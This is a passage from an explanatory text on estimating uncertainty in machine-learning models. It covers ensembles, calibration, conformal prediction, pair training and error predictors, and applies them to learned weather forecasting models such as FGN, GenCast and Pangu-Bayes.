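But different designs can also share errors. When trained on 30,000 faces, Wang and colleagues' convolutional and transformer networks generated similar images from the same noise. With less training data, both types showed the bias towards the average image. Errors in the data are even harder to expose, because they affect every type of network.

A richer posterior could help in the same way as a wider set of models. If it included both smooth and oscillating curves that fit the observations, it would show high uncertainty on the left of the test curve. With 100 points, variational inference reported about twice the reference variance, averaged over the left and the rest of the curve. In the main text, Jiménez and colleagues attribute the higher estimates from Bayesian methods to a failure to learn the true process, but in the appendix they call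 them more careful and realistic. The average can't show which interpretation is right, because a useful estimate must be high in the right places.

Disagreement can still be useful when it is incomplete. In the curve experiment, data variation and training variation were strongly correlated across inputs. An ensemble that measures only training variation can therefore rank inputs reasonably well by total variance, even if its estimates are too small. This ranking can help a developer decide where to collect more data, but it may miss inputs where all the models make the same mistake.

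### Disagreement as a lower bound

Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. Mathematically, disagreement between models sets a minimum for their average error, but not a maximum. The four weather models in the earlier example predicted 18, 20, 23 and 27°C, with a variance of 11.5. Whatever the true average temperature is, the average squared error of these predictions is at least 11.5, because it equals the variance plus the squared bias. Alamri and colleagues' formula gives a similar result for the log score, where the models' average KL divergence from the truth, KL(q‖p*), is at least the mutual information.

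The variance of the four predictions, 11.5, is a lower bound on their average squared error, but a single prediction or the average of the four can have a smaller squared error. If the true value is 24°C, the prediction of 23°C has a squared error of 1, and a forecaster who publishes the average, 22°C, makes a squared error of 4.

Approximate posteriors create a further problem, because the models being compared are random draws of the weights rather than separately trained networks. If the posterior is too wide, most draws may be much worse than the network a developer would use. The difference can be large, as with the Laplace approximation's variance of 4.211. The test curve always lies between −1 and 1, so a model that predicted 0 everywhere would have an average squared error of at most 1, and 4.211 isn't a plausible lower bound on a trained network's error. The average of the Laplace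 predictions was off by 0.133, slightly less than the deep ensemble's 0.147.

The settings may have contributed to the overestimates. The curve experiment used the same constants for the width of the Laplace posterior and the same step size for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at every dataset size. Better settings might give much smaller variances, but a user with a single dataset has no reference variance to check the settings against.

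Small ensembles can also overestimate variance by chance. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, the variance calculated from ten members has a standard error of about 47% of the true value.

The advice fits the deep and bootstrap ensembles in these experiments, whose average estimates were below the reference in all three tests. It is unsafe for an unchecked approximate posterior. Jiménez and colleagues also recommend using several methods and assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. The Laplace estimate was about 600 times the deep ensemble's on the same 100 points. Using several methods would have exposed that problem but not shown which estimate was closer to the reference.

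## Checks against outside evidence

The Laplace approximation and the deep ensemble gave very different uncertainty estimates for the same 100 points. To find out how far either model is from the truth, a developer needs real outcomes that were not used in training. These outcomes come from the true process, so they can expose errors that every model in an ensemble shares.

### Log loss, coverage and calibration curves

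A model's average log loss on held-out data is the sum of the true distribution's entropy and the KL divergence from that distribution to the model's. The entropy is the same for every model tested on the same data, so it cancels when their losses are compared. If one model's average loss is 1.30 bits and another's is 1.10, the second model's KL divergence is about 0.20 bits lower, however random the true process is. For discrete outcomes such as words, entropy can't be negative, so the loss is an upper limit on the KL divergence.

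Coverage is the share of real outcomes that fall inside a model's intervals. With 100 independent outcomes, the measured coverage of a true 90% interval has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a result of 87% is consistent with true coverage of 90%. With 10,000 outcomes, the standard error is 0.3 points.

For yes-or-no events, developers often plot a calibration curve. They group similar forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened. The expected calibration error summarizes the gaps:

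ECE = E[ |E(Y|Z) − Z| ]

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that binning forecasts can hide errors in opposite directions. For example, a bin might contain equal numbers of 62% and 78% forecasts, for events that happen 72% and 68% of the time, respectively. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 70%, so the measured error is zero, although every forecast is off by 10 points.

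A forecaster can also get a low calibration error without any skill. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency does at least as well on earlier calibration measures as one who reports the true probability in each case.

### Average and local calibration

If half the inputs always give "yes" and the other half always give "no", a forecaster who gives every input a 50% chance of "yes" is perfectly calibrated but does not know which answer any particular input will give. The table compares this case with a process in which every answer is a fair coin flip.

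| Quantity | Every answer is a coin flip | Half always yes, half always no |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Average log loss | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the true process, given the input | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| KL divergence | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Chance that two answers to the same input agree | 50% | 100% |

Calibration still has practical value. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts loses, on average, exactly what the forecasts imply. If the fruit grower gets a calibrated 50% forecast of frost every night, the grower does best to cover the trees every night, at an expected cost of $5. The actual cost also averages $5, because the $10 is wasted on half the nights. But a grower who knew which nights would be frosty would lose nothing.

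*Beyond calibration* (2022) studies this remaining error, called grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same forecast to inputs with different true probabilities. Developers can look for it by dividing inputs with the same forecast into smaller groups. If it rains on 70% of all days with a 70% forecast, but on 90% of those days inland and 50% on the coast, and the two groups have equal numbers of days, the true probabilities have a variance of at least 0.04. The variance is higher if the probabilities also differ within each group. When groups are small, chance differences in their observed rates make a simple estimate too high.

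### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out errors to set the width of an interval. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the common "split" version for a model that predicts a single number:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Calculate the absolute error of its prediction for each of the n cases in the other part, called the calibration set.
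3. Sort the errors and find the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, for 90% coverage.
4. Add that error to each new prediction and subtract it to get the ends of the interval.

Here are 19 invented errors from a temperature model, in °C, already sorted:

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.1, 4.5

Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, the interval extends on each side of the forecast by the 18th smallest error, which is 3.1°C. A forecast of 20°C therefore gets an interval from 16.9 to 23.1°C.

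*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds because the new error, when ranked with the calibration errors, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The interval contains the real temperature if the new error takes one of the lowest 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. A finite interval with this coverage requires at least nine calibration errors. With eight, the formula would use the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

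The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one process meet this condition. The model itself doesn't have to be good, but a poor one gets wider intervals. If all the forecasts are 2°C too low, the calibration errors include this bias and the interval widens. However, the method treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If the thermometers read 2°C too high in both the training and the calibration data, the calibration errors won't include this bias.

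The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) points out that the size of the calibration set determines how stable the achieved coverage is. With 19 errors, coverage has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points across calibration sets and about an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation is 0.9 points.

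### Prediction sets from generated samples

A generative model produces many samples instead of one prediction, so its users need a different measure of error. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (2022) uses the distance from the real outcome to the nearest sample. The method computes this distance for each calibration example, then applies the usual conformal rule to choose one of the distances as a radius. For a new input, the prediction set contains every point within that radius of at least one sample.

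This set can have gaps. If the samples are all close to +1 or −1 and the radius is 0.2, the set covers the areas around those two values and leaves out zero. A conventional interval covering both areas would include everything between them. Average coverage is still at least 90% even if the generative model is poor, because the real outcomes are then further from the samples, which makes the radius larger.

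Placing a ball of the same radius around every sample wastes space on unlikely outcomes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, instead group the samples into clusters and fit a Gaussian to each. Their prediction set is a union of ellipsoids, one per cluster. They argue that simple sets are also easier to use, since a wind-farm operator can plan for a wind speed of 10 to 20 metres per second more easily than for four ranges with tiny gaps between them. In their tests, which included climate simulation, the method gave smaller and simpler sets than placing a ball around every sample.

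For text, distance is less useful because a question can have many acceptable answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) aims to produce a set of answers that contains at least one acceptable answer with high probability. It also describes an earlier method, conformal language modelling, which generates answers one at a time and keeps those that are good enough and different enough from the others. Even when the guarantee holds, the user has to work out which answers in the set are acceptable.

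### Coverage for each input

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over inputs. Suppose 80% of days are calm and 20% are stormy. If the intervals contain the real temperature on every calm day but on only half of the stormy days, when people most need them, their overall coverage is still 90%.

One remedy is to calibrate calm and stormy days separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this guarantees 90% coverage within each group, provided the developer chooses the groups without looking at the calibration data. Each group needs enough calibration errors of its own, so the groups can't be very narrow.

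No method can usefully extend the guarantee to every input when inputs vary continuously. The book proves that a method with 90% coverage at every input, whatever the true process, would have to give an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time. An exact input, such as a pressure of 1,013.2746 hPa, almost never appears in the data, so the data can't rule out a narrow spike in the true curve there. A method that allows for every possible process has to allow for that spike.

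Researchers have looked for guarantees between these extremes. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method that ensures coverage for each group in a chosen collection. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) obtains coverage for each input, but the result depends on assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

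Checking narrower groups still wouldn't show where the uncertainty comes from. A 90% interval of ±3.1°C might be wide because the weather is random or because the model is poor, and with only one outcome per input, the errors can look the same in both cases.

### Two answers to the same input

In the table of yes-or-no answers, the two processes differ in how often a second answer agrees with the first. *Experts Don't Cheat*, by Daniel Johnson and colleagues, uses this difference by training a model on pairs of answers. The more the first answer helps the model predict the second, the less information the model had about the true probabilities.

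Let p̂(y) be the model's probability for answer y, and p̂(y|y) its probability that the second answer is y when the first one was. The estimated epistemic variance is

V(y) = p̂(y) × [p̂(y|y) − p̂(y)]

For fair coin flips, p̂(yes) and p̂(yes|yes) are both 0.5, so V is 0. If half the inputs always give yes, the other half always give no, and the model can't distinguish them, p̂(yes|yes) is 1 and V is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If half the inputs instead give yes 80% of the time and the others 20%, both answers are yes in (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 34% of pairs, so p̂(yes|yes) = 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 and V = 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09. This is correct because each true probability differs from the forecast of 0.5 by 0.3, and 0.3² = 0.09.

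The formula assumes that the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated. If they are, V equals the squared gap between the model's probability and the true one, averaged over inputs that the model treats alike. Johnson and colleagues use this to derive a confidence interval in which the gap is smaller than √(V/0.05) for at least 95% of inputs. When V is 0.0005, the limit is 0.1. When V is 0.09, the limit is above 1, so it is useless.

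For yes-or-no answers, a calibration set of real pairs makes it possible to drop the assumption. Code the answers y₁ and y₂ as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and average this product over the pairs:

(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)

The random parts of the two answers are independent, so the product of the answers' differences from the forecast p̂ averages (p − p̂)², the squared error of the model's probability. With a forecast of 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the answers match and −0.25 when they differ, so it averages 0 for fair coin flips and 0.25 for inputs with fixed answers. Johnson and colleagues compare such products with the model's variance estimates and widen the confidence intervals if the estimates are too small.

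### Results of training on pairs

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label, so the predictions could be checked against the observed shares. In a harder version, the researchers scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra classes. The table compares the epistemic variance that each method predicted with the actual squared error. Both are summed over the possible labels and averaged over pictures.

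| Method | Predicted, original task | Actual, original task | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network, counting all variation as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Pair training, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training, network with a Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

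The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its members disagreed no more than before. The estimates from pair training rose with the error. They were also the most accurate when the researchers compared predictions and errors within groups of similar estimates rather than only on average.

A second test used sentences about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". For these longer answers, the model's confidence is p̂(y)/p̂(y|y), which is 1 if seeing the answer first doesn't change its probability. The model hadn't learned the 2,506th digit, and its confidence was only 0.25 when it generated a sentence giving that digit as six. If the model is calibrated, the share of answers that the true process would never give is at most one minus the average confidence.

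This limit held for most groups of answers, and filtering by confidence worked at least as well as the alternatives, including grouping answers by meaning. But some confidence values were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases they reached about 10,000, usually when the first answer was garbled and unlike anything in the training data.

The true process in these experiments is the distribution of answers in the data. If most experts share a misconception, a model that reproduces their answers perfectly will usually repeat it. Pair training would correctly show no gap between the model and the data, even though the experts' usual answer is wrong.

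### More than two answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of answers per input. In its example, a model predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. When the model forecasts 50%, two doctors' independent opinions on each scan can show whether the scans are ambiguous or the model can't read them.

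A higher-order model predicts a mixture of probabilities, such as "half of these scans have a probability of 0 and half have a probability of 1". It is higher-order calibrated if that mixture matches the distribution of true probabilities among the inputs that receive the same prediction. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over those inputs, whatever the true process is. As with ordinary calibration, the estimate is correct on average but could be wrong for any single scan.

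Two answers reveal the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not the rest of the mixture. Compare these two invented groups of scans:

- In group A, a quarter of the scans always get a yes, a quarter always get a no, and half get a yes 50% of the time.
- In group B, a third of the scans always get a yes, and the rest get a yes 25% of the time.

In both groups, half of all opinions are yes, and both opinions are yes in 37.5% of pairs. The average entropy is 0.50 bits in group A and 0.54 bits in group B, so pairs of opinions can't determine it exactly. Three opinions per scan distinguish the groups, because all three are yes for 31% of scans in group A and 34% in group B. If the developer measures uncertainty by variance instead of entropy, two opinions per scan are enough to determine the average.

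Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the approximation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the number of answers, k, grows. But one of their methods, which adjusts an existing model, needs an amount of data that grows with the number of possible labels raised to the power k. With ten labels and five answers, there are 100,000 combinations. Repeated answers are also unavailable for many questions. For example, a patient's illness has only one outcome.

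The definition also provides a test for ensembles and Bayesian networks, which already predict mixtures. A developer who has repeated answers to the same question can check, without retraining, whether an ensemble's predicted mixture matches the real one.

### Learning to predict errors

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, train a second model to predict the errors of the first. The name stands for "direct epistemic uncertainty prediction". After training the main model, the developer calculates its loss on each held-out case and trains the error predictor to estimate that loss from the input. Subtracting an estimate of the noise leaves the epistemic part:

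u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

Here e(x) is the predicted loss and a(x) is the aleatoric uncertainty of the true process. In the earlier example, the temperature model is 2°C too low and the noise variance is 1, so the average squared error is 5. An accurate error predictor outputs 5, and subtracting the noise variance gives 4, the square of the 2°C error.

The error predictor has to be trained on the main model's losses on held-out cases. Lahlou and colleagues warn that training it on the main model's training data generally makes the uncertainty estimate too low, because the main model has already fitted those cases.

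Estimating the noise is harder. In some computer simulations it is known to be zero, and in other cases the developer can sometimes repeat a measurement and calculate its variance. Otherwise, Lahlou and colleagues suggest setting a(x) to zero, which makes u(x) an upper estimate. This still ranks inputs correctly if the noise is about the same for all of them. Using the main model's own predicted variance as a(x) would be a mistake, because that variance can absorb the model's error. In the temperature example, the predicted variance would be 5, so u(x) would be 5 − 5 = 0.

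If a forecaster always gives 50%, the log loss is exactly 1 bit on every case, so a perfect error predictor learns e(x) = 1 everywhere. The epistemic part of that loss is 0 if the answers are random and 1 bit if each input has a fixed answer, but the error predictor's output is the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires collecting repeated answers for the same input or knowing the noise from another source.

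The error predictor is also a learned model, with limited data and its own biases. If the held-out data contains only two storms, it may badly misjudge the errors in storms. The errors it has to predict can also change while a learner keeps collecting data, because a large error on a case often becomes small once the main model trains on that case. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra information, such as how much training data lies near the input and how much an ensemble disagrees there. In their experiments in this setting, the input alone was not enough for reliable estimates.

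*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025), by Gollakota and colleagues, examines when an error predictor can do better than the main model's own estimate of its loss. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), the paper shows that an error predictor can have a substantial advantage only if the main model violates multicalibration by a similar amount. Multicalibration is calibration within many overlapping groups of inputs as well as overall.

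A 70% forecast of rain implies an average log loss of 0.88 bits. On the coast, where it rains on 50% of the days with that forecast, the average loss is 1.13 bits. An error predictor could learn that coastal forecasts have a higher loss than they imply, but the developer could use the same finding to lower the coastal forecast to 50%. A useful error predictor is therefore also evidence that the main model could improve.

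### When conditions change

Held-out data provide evidence only about the process that produced them, and that process may change. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) raises the question of why predictions that have been calibrated so far should stay calibrated, which past frequencies alone can't answer. For example, if a model's errors are normally distributed around zero, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. If the standard deviation of the errors later doubles, the same interval contains only about 59% of outcomes.

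*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) addresses a change that is easier to correct, in which the mix of inputs changes but the outcomes for any given input keep the same probabilities. Suppose 10% of the calibration days are stormy, but half the days in the new setting will be. The method gives each stormy day's error a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each calm day's error a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The developer has to know or estimate these ratios, and no weight can make up for a kind of weather that is missing from the calibration set.

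*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also allows the relationship between inputs and outcomes to change, but only within a class of changes that the developer specifies beforehand. An unexpected change, such as one caused by a faulty new sensor, may fall outside that class.

Pair training and error predictors can both fail when conditions differ from those in the training data. A model trained on pairs may have learned that the first answer adds no useful information, and continue to ignore it in a setting where it would help. An error predictor may likewise keep predicting small errors because past errors were small. Lahlou and colleagues note that developers can train an error predictor on errors from somewhat different conditions, but only once they have outcomes from those conditions.

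New outcomes can quickly reveal a large change in coverage. If coverage is still 90%, about 18 of the next 20 independent outcomes should fall inside the intervals. If it has dropped to 59%, only about 12 will, and the chance of seeing 12 or fewer at 90% coverage is about 0.04%. A daily weather forecaster could notice the drop within a few weeks, but someone who forecasts the climate decades ahead can't wait for 20 outcomes.

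## Weather forecasting with both kinds of uncertainty

Weather is a good test of methods for estimating uncertainty because forecasters find out within days whether they were right. The atmosphere is chaotic, so differences too small for any instrument to detect today can lead to very different weather next week. Even a perfect model would therefore have to give a range of forecasts. Some learned models can also generate samples quickly, producing a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one chip.

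Meteorologists call a set of sampled forecasts an ensemble, whether the forecasts come from one model or several. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces an ensemble of 50 forecasts with a model based on physical equations. It starts each forecast from a slightly different estimate of the current weather and makes random changes to parts of the model. Researchers usually compare learned models with this ensemble.

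### Spread-skill ratio and CRPS

The spread-skill ratio divides the spread of a set of forecasts by the error of their average. The spread is the square root of the forecasts' variance averaged over many cases, and the "skill" is the root-mean-square error of the average forecast. If the real weather behaves like one more sample from the set, the ratio is close to 1. A ratio below 1 means that the forecasts are overconfident on average.

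Like average calibration, the ratio can hide a spread that is too large on some days and too small on others. Suppose half the days are calm, with a spread of 2°C and a typical error of 1°C, and half are stormy, with a spread of 1°C and a typical error of 2°C. The average variance and the average squared error are both 2.5, so the ratio is 1, even though the spread is larger on the days with smaller errors.

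The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole forecast distribution. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower values are better. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz

where 1(z ≥ y) is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Two independent samples from the forecast, x₁ and x₂, are enough for an unbiased estimate:

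½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first term penalizes the samples' distance from the outcome, and the second rewards spread among them. If the samples are 18 and 22°C and the actual temperature is 25°C, the average distance is (7 + 3)/2 = 5 and half the gap between the samples is 2, so the score is 5 − 2 = 3. If the actual temperature is 21°C, the score is 2 − 2 = 0, as it is for any outcome between the two samples.

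A model can't keep improving its score by scattering its samples more widely, because two samples will often land far from the outcome on the same side. If real temperatures are normally distributed around the forecast mean with a standard deviation of 1°C, a normal forecast with the right spread has an average score of 0.56, where lower is better. A forecast with no spread averages 0.80, and one with three times the right spread averages 0.83.

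### How FGN makes a forecast

Google DeepMind's weather model FGN (short for "functional generative network") uses the two-sample score as its training loss. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, designed it to represent both kinds of uncertainty. It makes each forecast as follows:

1. The program selects one of four trained networks and uses it for the whole forecast.
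2. The network receives the two most recent states of the atmosphere. Each state includes temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at about a million points around the globe, many of them at 13 heights.
3. The program draws 32 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and feeds them into layers throughout the network.
4. The network calculates the weather six hours later.
5. The program feeds the result back in, draws 32 new random numbers and repeats the process until the forecast reaches day 15.

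Each network makes 14 forecasts, for a total of 56.

The network turns the 32 random numbers into variation across 87 million outputs, so it can't vary each location independently. Alet and colleagues think this is why the forecasts have realistic patterns across whole regions, even though the training loss scores each location separately.

The researchers describe the random numbers as small changes to the network's weights. But training fixes how the random numbers change the weights, so the variation they produce is the spread of one learned process. Only the differences between the four networks represent uncertainty about the model. The networks started from different random weights but learned from the same data, so the differences between them leave out any bias they share and most of the variation that would come from training on different data.

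Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier diffusion model from Google DeepMind and the first learned model to clearly outperform ECMWF's set of forecasts. They tested both on weather from 2023 and separately scored each combination of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). FGN had a lower CRPS for 99.9% of these combinations, by an average of 6.5%. Its spread-skill ratios were close to 1 at all lead times, while GenCast's were slightly worse in roughly the first week.

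### How much do four networks help?

FGN's lower CRPS doesn't show how useful the ensemble of four networks is, because FGN differs from GenCast in several other ways. Alet and colleagues also tested smaller versions with a single network:

| Version of FGN | Networks | Layers per network | Time step | Trained on multi-step forecasts | Combinations where it matches or beats GenCast | Average CRPS gain |
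|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, basic training | 1 | 16 | 12 hours | No | 91% | 2.7% |
| Small, further training | 1 | 16 | 12 hours | Yes | 99.8% | 4.0% |
| Full | 4 | 24 | 6 hours | Yes | 99.9% | 6.5% |

A single network about the size of GenCast thus achieves more than half of the total gain. The last step in the table, from 4.0% to 6.5%, combines more networks, larger networks and shorter time steps. The table doesn't compare one large network with four, so it doesn't show how much the ensemble adds.

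The spread-skill ratio doesn't settle the matter either, because a single network can also have a ratio near 1. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) trained one network that uses random noise to vary its forecasts. In tests on 2020 weather, the network's spread was slightly too large during the first day and then somewhat too small, but the ratios were close to 1 overall. This is probably partly because training on CRPS, like maximum likelihood, widens the learned distribution to cover patterns in the training data that the network has failed to learn.

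FGN's ratio is calculated from all 56 forecasts, so it doesn't show how much of the spread comes from disagreement between networks. Four networks also give only a rough estimate of that disagreement. If their predictions are normally distributed, the estimated variance has a standard error of 82% of the true value.

According to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), epistemic uncertainty has received little attention in learned atmospheric models. The paper credits two systems, including FGN, with approximating this uncertainty by training several networks.

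### A faulty training run

During development, one of FGN's networks produced some forecasts that became unstable as it repeatedly processed its own output. Alet and colleagues discovered this from the power spectra of forecasts for 2022, which show how much of the variation in the weather occurs at each length scale. They discarded the network, trained a replacement with a different seed and checked that its forecasts for the same year were normal.

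If the researchers had kept the faulty network, it would have supplied 14 of the 56 forecasts. Its disagreement with the others would have increased the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, even though they could tell from a simple check that its forecasts were wrong. An ensemble is meant to contain plausible models, so its developers have to decide which models to exclude.

### Pangu-Bayes

Pangu-Bayes separates uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the current weather. In *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first trained an ordinary forecasting network and then replaced each weight with a normal distribution. A second network learned to make random changes to the current weather state that depend on the conditions. Pangu-Bayes produces 48 forecasts at a time by drawing eight sets of weights and running six forecasts with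 each. It keeps the same weights throughout a forecast but randomly changes the weather state again at every six-hour step.

Hu and colleagues use the law of total variance to divide the variance of any forecast quantity Y, where θ stands for the weights and η (eta) for the changes to the weather state:

Var(Y) = E_θ[Var_η(Y|θ)] + Var_θ(E_η[Y|θ])

The first term represents uncertainty about the weather state, and the second represents uncertainty about the weights. The researchers estimate the second term from the average forecast for each of the eight sets of weights, but each average comes from only six forecasts and so varies by chance. If the eight sets of weights were identical and the first term were 6, the averages would still have an expected variance of 6/6 = 1. The estimate of the second term is therefore too high by one-sixth of the first term, on average, unless the researchers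 subtract that amount.

The posterior over weights is also narrow, because it treats every weight as independent and centres on a single trained network. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out uncertainty about the network's design, the training data and changes in conditions.

A test on 88 tropical cyclones from 2023 used two sets of forecasts, one representing only uncertainty about the weather state and the other only uncertainty about the model's weights. The state forecasts had a lower error for the cyclone's track from at least one starting time in 69 cyclones (78%). The weight forecasts had a lower error for its intensity from at least one starting time in 58 (66%).

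Hu and colleagues conclude that varying the weather state helps more consistently with tracks, and that varying the weights more often helps with intensity, though less clearly. This makes physical sense, because large-scale winds steer a cyclone, while its strength depends on small-scale processes near its centre that global models represent poorly. But doing better for at least one starting time is a weak test. If the two sources were equally useful and a cyclone had three independent starting times, a given source would have an 88% chance of doing better at least once.

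In 37 cyclones, both patterns appeared at the same starting time. For these starting times, the state forecasts reduced track error by an average of 27% across two measures, while the weight forecasts reduced intensity error by an average of only 2.5% across four measures. These figures are probably too favourable because Hu and colleagues selected starting times that showed both patterns. They caution against treating the results as typical.

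At most lead times, varying the model's weights produced a wider range of cyclone positions than varying the weather state, but the forecasts that varied the state had smaller track errors. For example, they predicted earlier that Typhoon Mawar would turn east in May 2023. A large epistemic variance may therefore come from forecasts that scatter around the wrong track.

On global weather in 2022, Pangu-Bayes had its best results for near-surface temperature at short and medium lead times, where its spread-skill ratio was fairly close to 1. Its spread was too small for some wind forecasts, and FGN and GenCast were generally more accurate at longer lead times.

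### Record-breaking weather

The average ratio of spread to error can be close to 1 even when the spread is far too small for rare events. Suppose the spread is 1°C every day and the typical error is also 1°C, except on one day in 1,000, when it is 10°C. The average squared error is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.1. Its square root is about 1.05°C, so the ratio is still 0.95.

Only a handful of the 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) explicitly address record-breaking events. Earlier learned models, which gave a single forecast, generally underestimated how often records would fall and by how much. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this underestimation comes from an unfair comparison. A model trained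 on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of them, whereas a single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible outcome.

Wessel and colleagues compared sets of forecasts for land temperatures in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's set, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. Overall, FGN predicted about as many records as occurred.

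These figures depend on what counts as the real temperature. The researchers checked the forecasts against ECMWF's own estimates of the weather, which combine observations with a physics-based model. FGN was trained on earlier estimates of the same kind, so it could have learned their systematic errors. Only 51% of the records in ERA5, another widely used reconstruction of past weather, were also records in these estimates. When Wessel and colleagues used measurements from weather stations instead, the two learned models still did better than ECMWF's, but 50–52% of records were above all their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's. The learned models may have missed so many partly because a forecast for a grid square of roughly 25 km can't capture every local peak.

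Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, looked at even more extreme heat, more than two local standard deviations above the old record. Two days ahead, FGN predicted 68% as many of these events as occurred, while ECMWF's set predicted more than eight times as many. FGN did 61% better than ECMWF on a score that covers only this extreme range and counts both misses and false alarms, because it assigned less probability to extreme heat that didn't arrive. When the heat did arrive, FGN's CRPS was 18% worse than ECMWF's.

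That last comparison favours a model that predicts extremes too often, because it leaves out false alarms. It also covers only 28 combinations of place and time, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. The results for wind were less encouraging, as FGN's ten-day forecasts predicted more than five times as many similarly extreme winds as occurred.

These tests show that learned models can predict temperatures above a local record, which some researchers had doubted. But Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a record in one place may resemble weather from other places in the model's training data. So predicting local records doesn't show that a model can predict weather unlike anything it was trained on.

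### Rainfall in Africa

Global averages can also hide poor results in regions with few observations. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) tested African rainfall forecasts from FGN, GenCast and GraphCast, an older Google DeepMind model that gives a single forecast. Google's philanthropic arm funded the work but had no role in its design or analysis. Rain gauges are sparse in much of Africa, so the researchers used three datasets that combine gauge and satellite measurements.

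They first recalibrated every model using past rainfall. Where the difference was statistically significant, FGN and GraphCast typically had a CRPS about 5% better than ECMWF's model. The learned models did better in wet regions, while ECMWF's did better in dry areas above 2,000 metres in two of the three datasets. In dry areas, only one dataset showed every model doing worse than a forecast based on the usual climate alone.

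After recalibration, GraphCast was nearly as good as FGN, although FGN had a clearer advantage at longer lead times. The recalibration used only the average of FGN's forecasts. If that average was the same on two days in the same climate zone, the recalibrated forecast was the same too, even if the original forecasts varied much more on one day. The study therefore tested how much information the average contained. It did not test whether FGN's own spread was right, or show that the spread is unimportant.

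### From weather to climate

Uncertainty about the model may matter little for tomorrow's forecast but a great deal for a climate projection. Mansfield and Christensen (2026), in *Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty quantification in weather and climate models*, studied this with Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations that behaves somewhat like the atmosphere. It has eight large-scale variables in a ring, each linked to 32 small, fast ones. Climate models can't calculate small processes such as individual clouds directly, so they estimate the overall effect of these processes from large-scale conditions. Mansfield and Christensen trained a Bayesian neural network on 800 examples to estimate the effect of the small variables in the same way.

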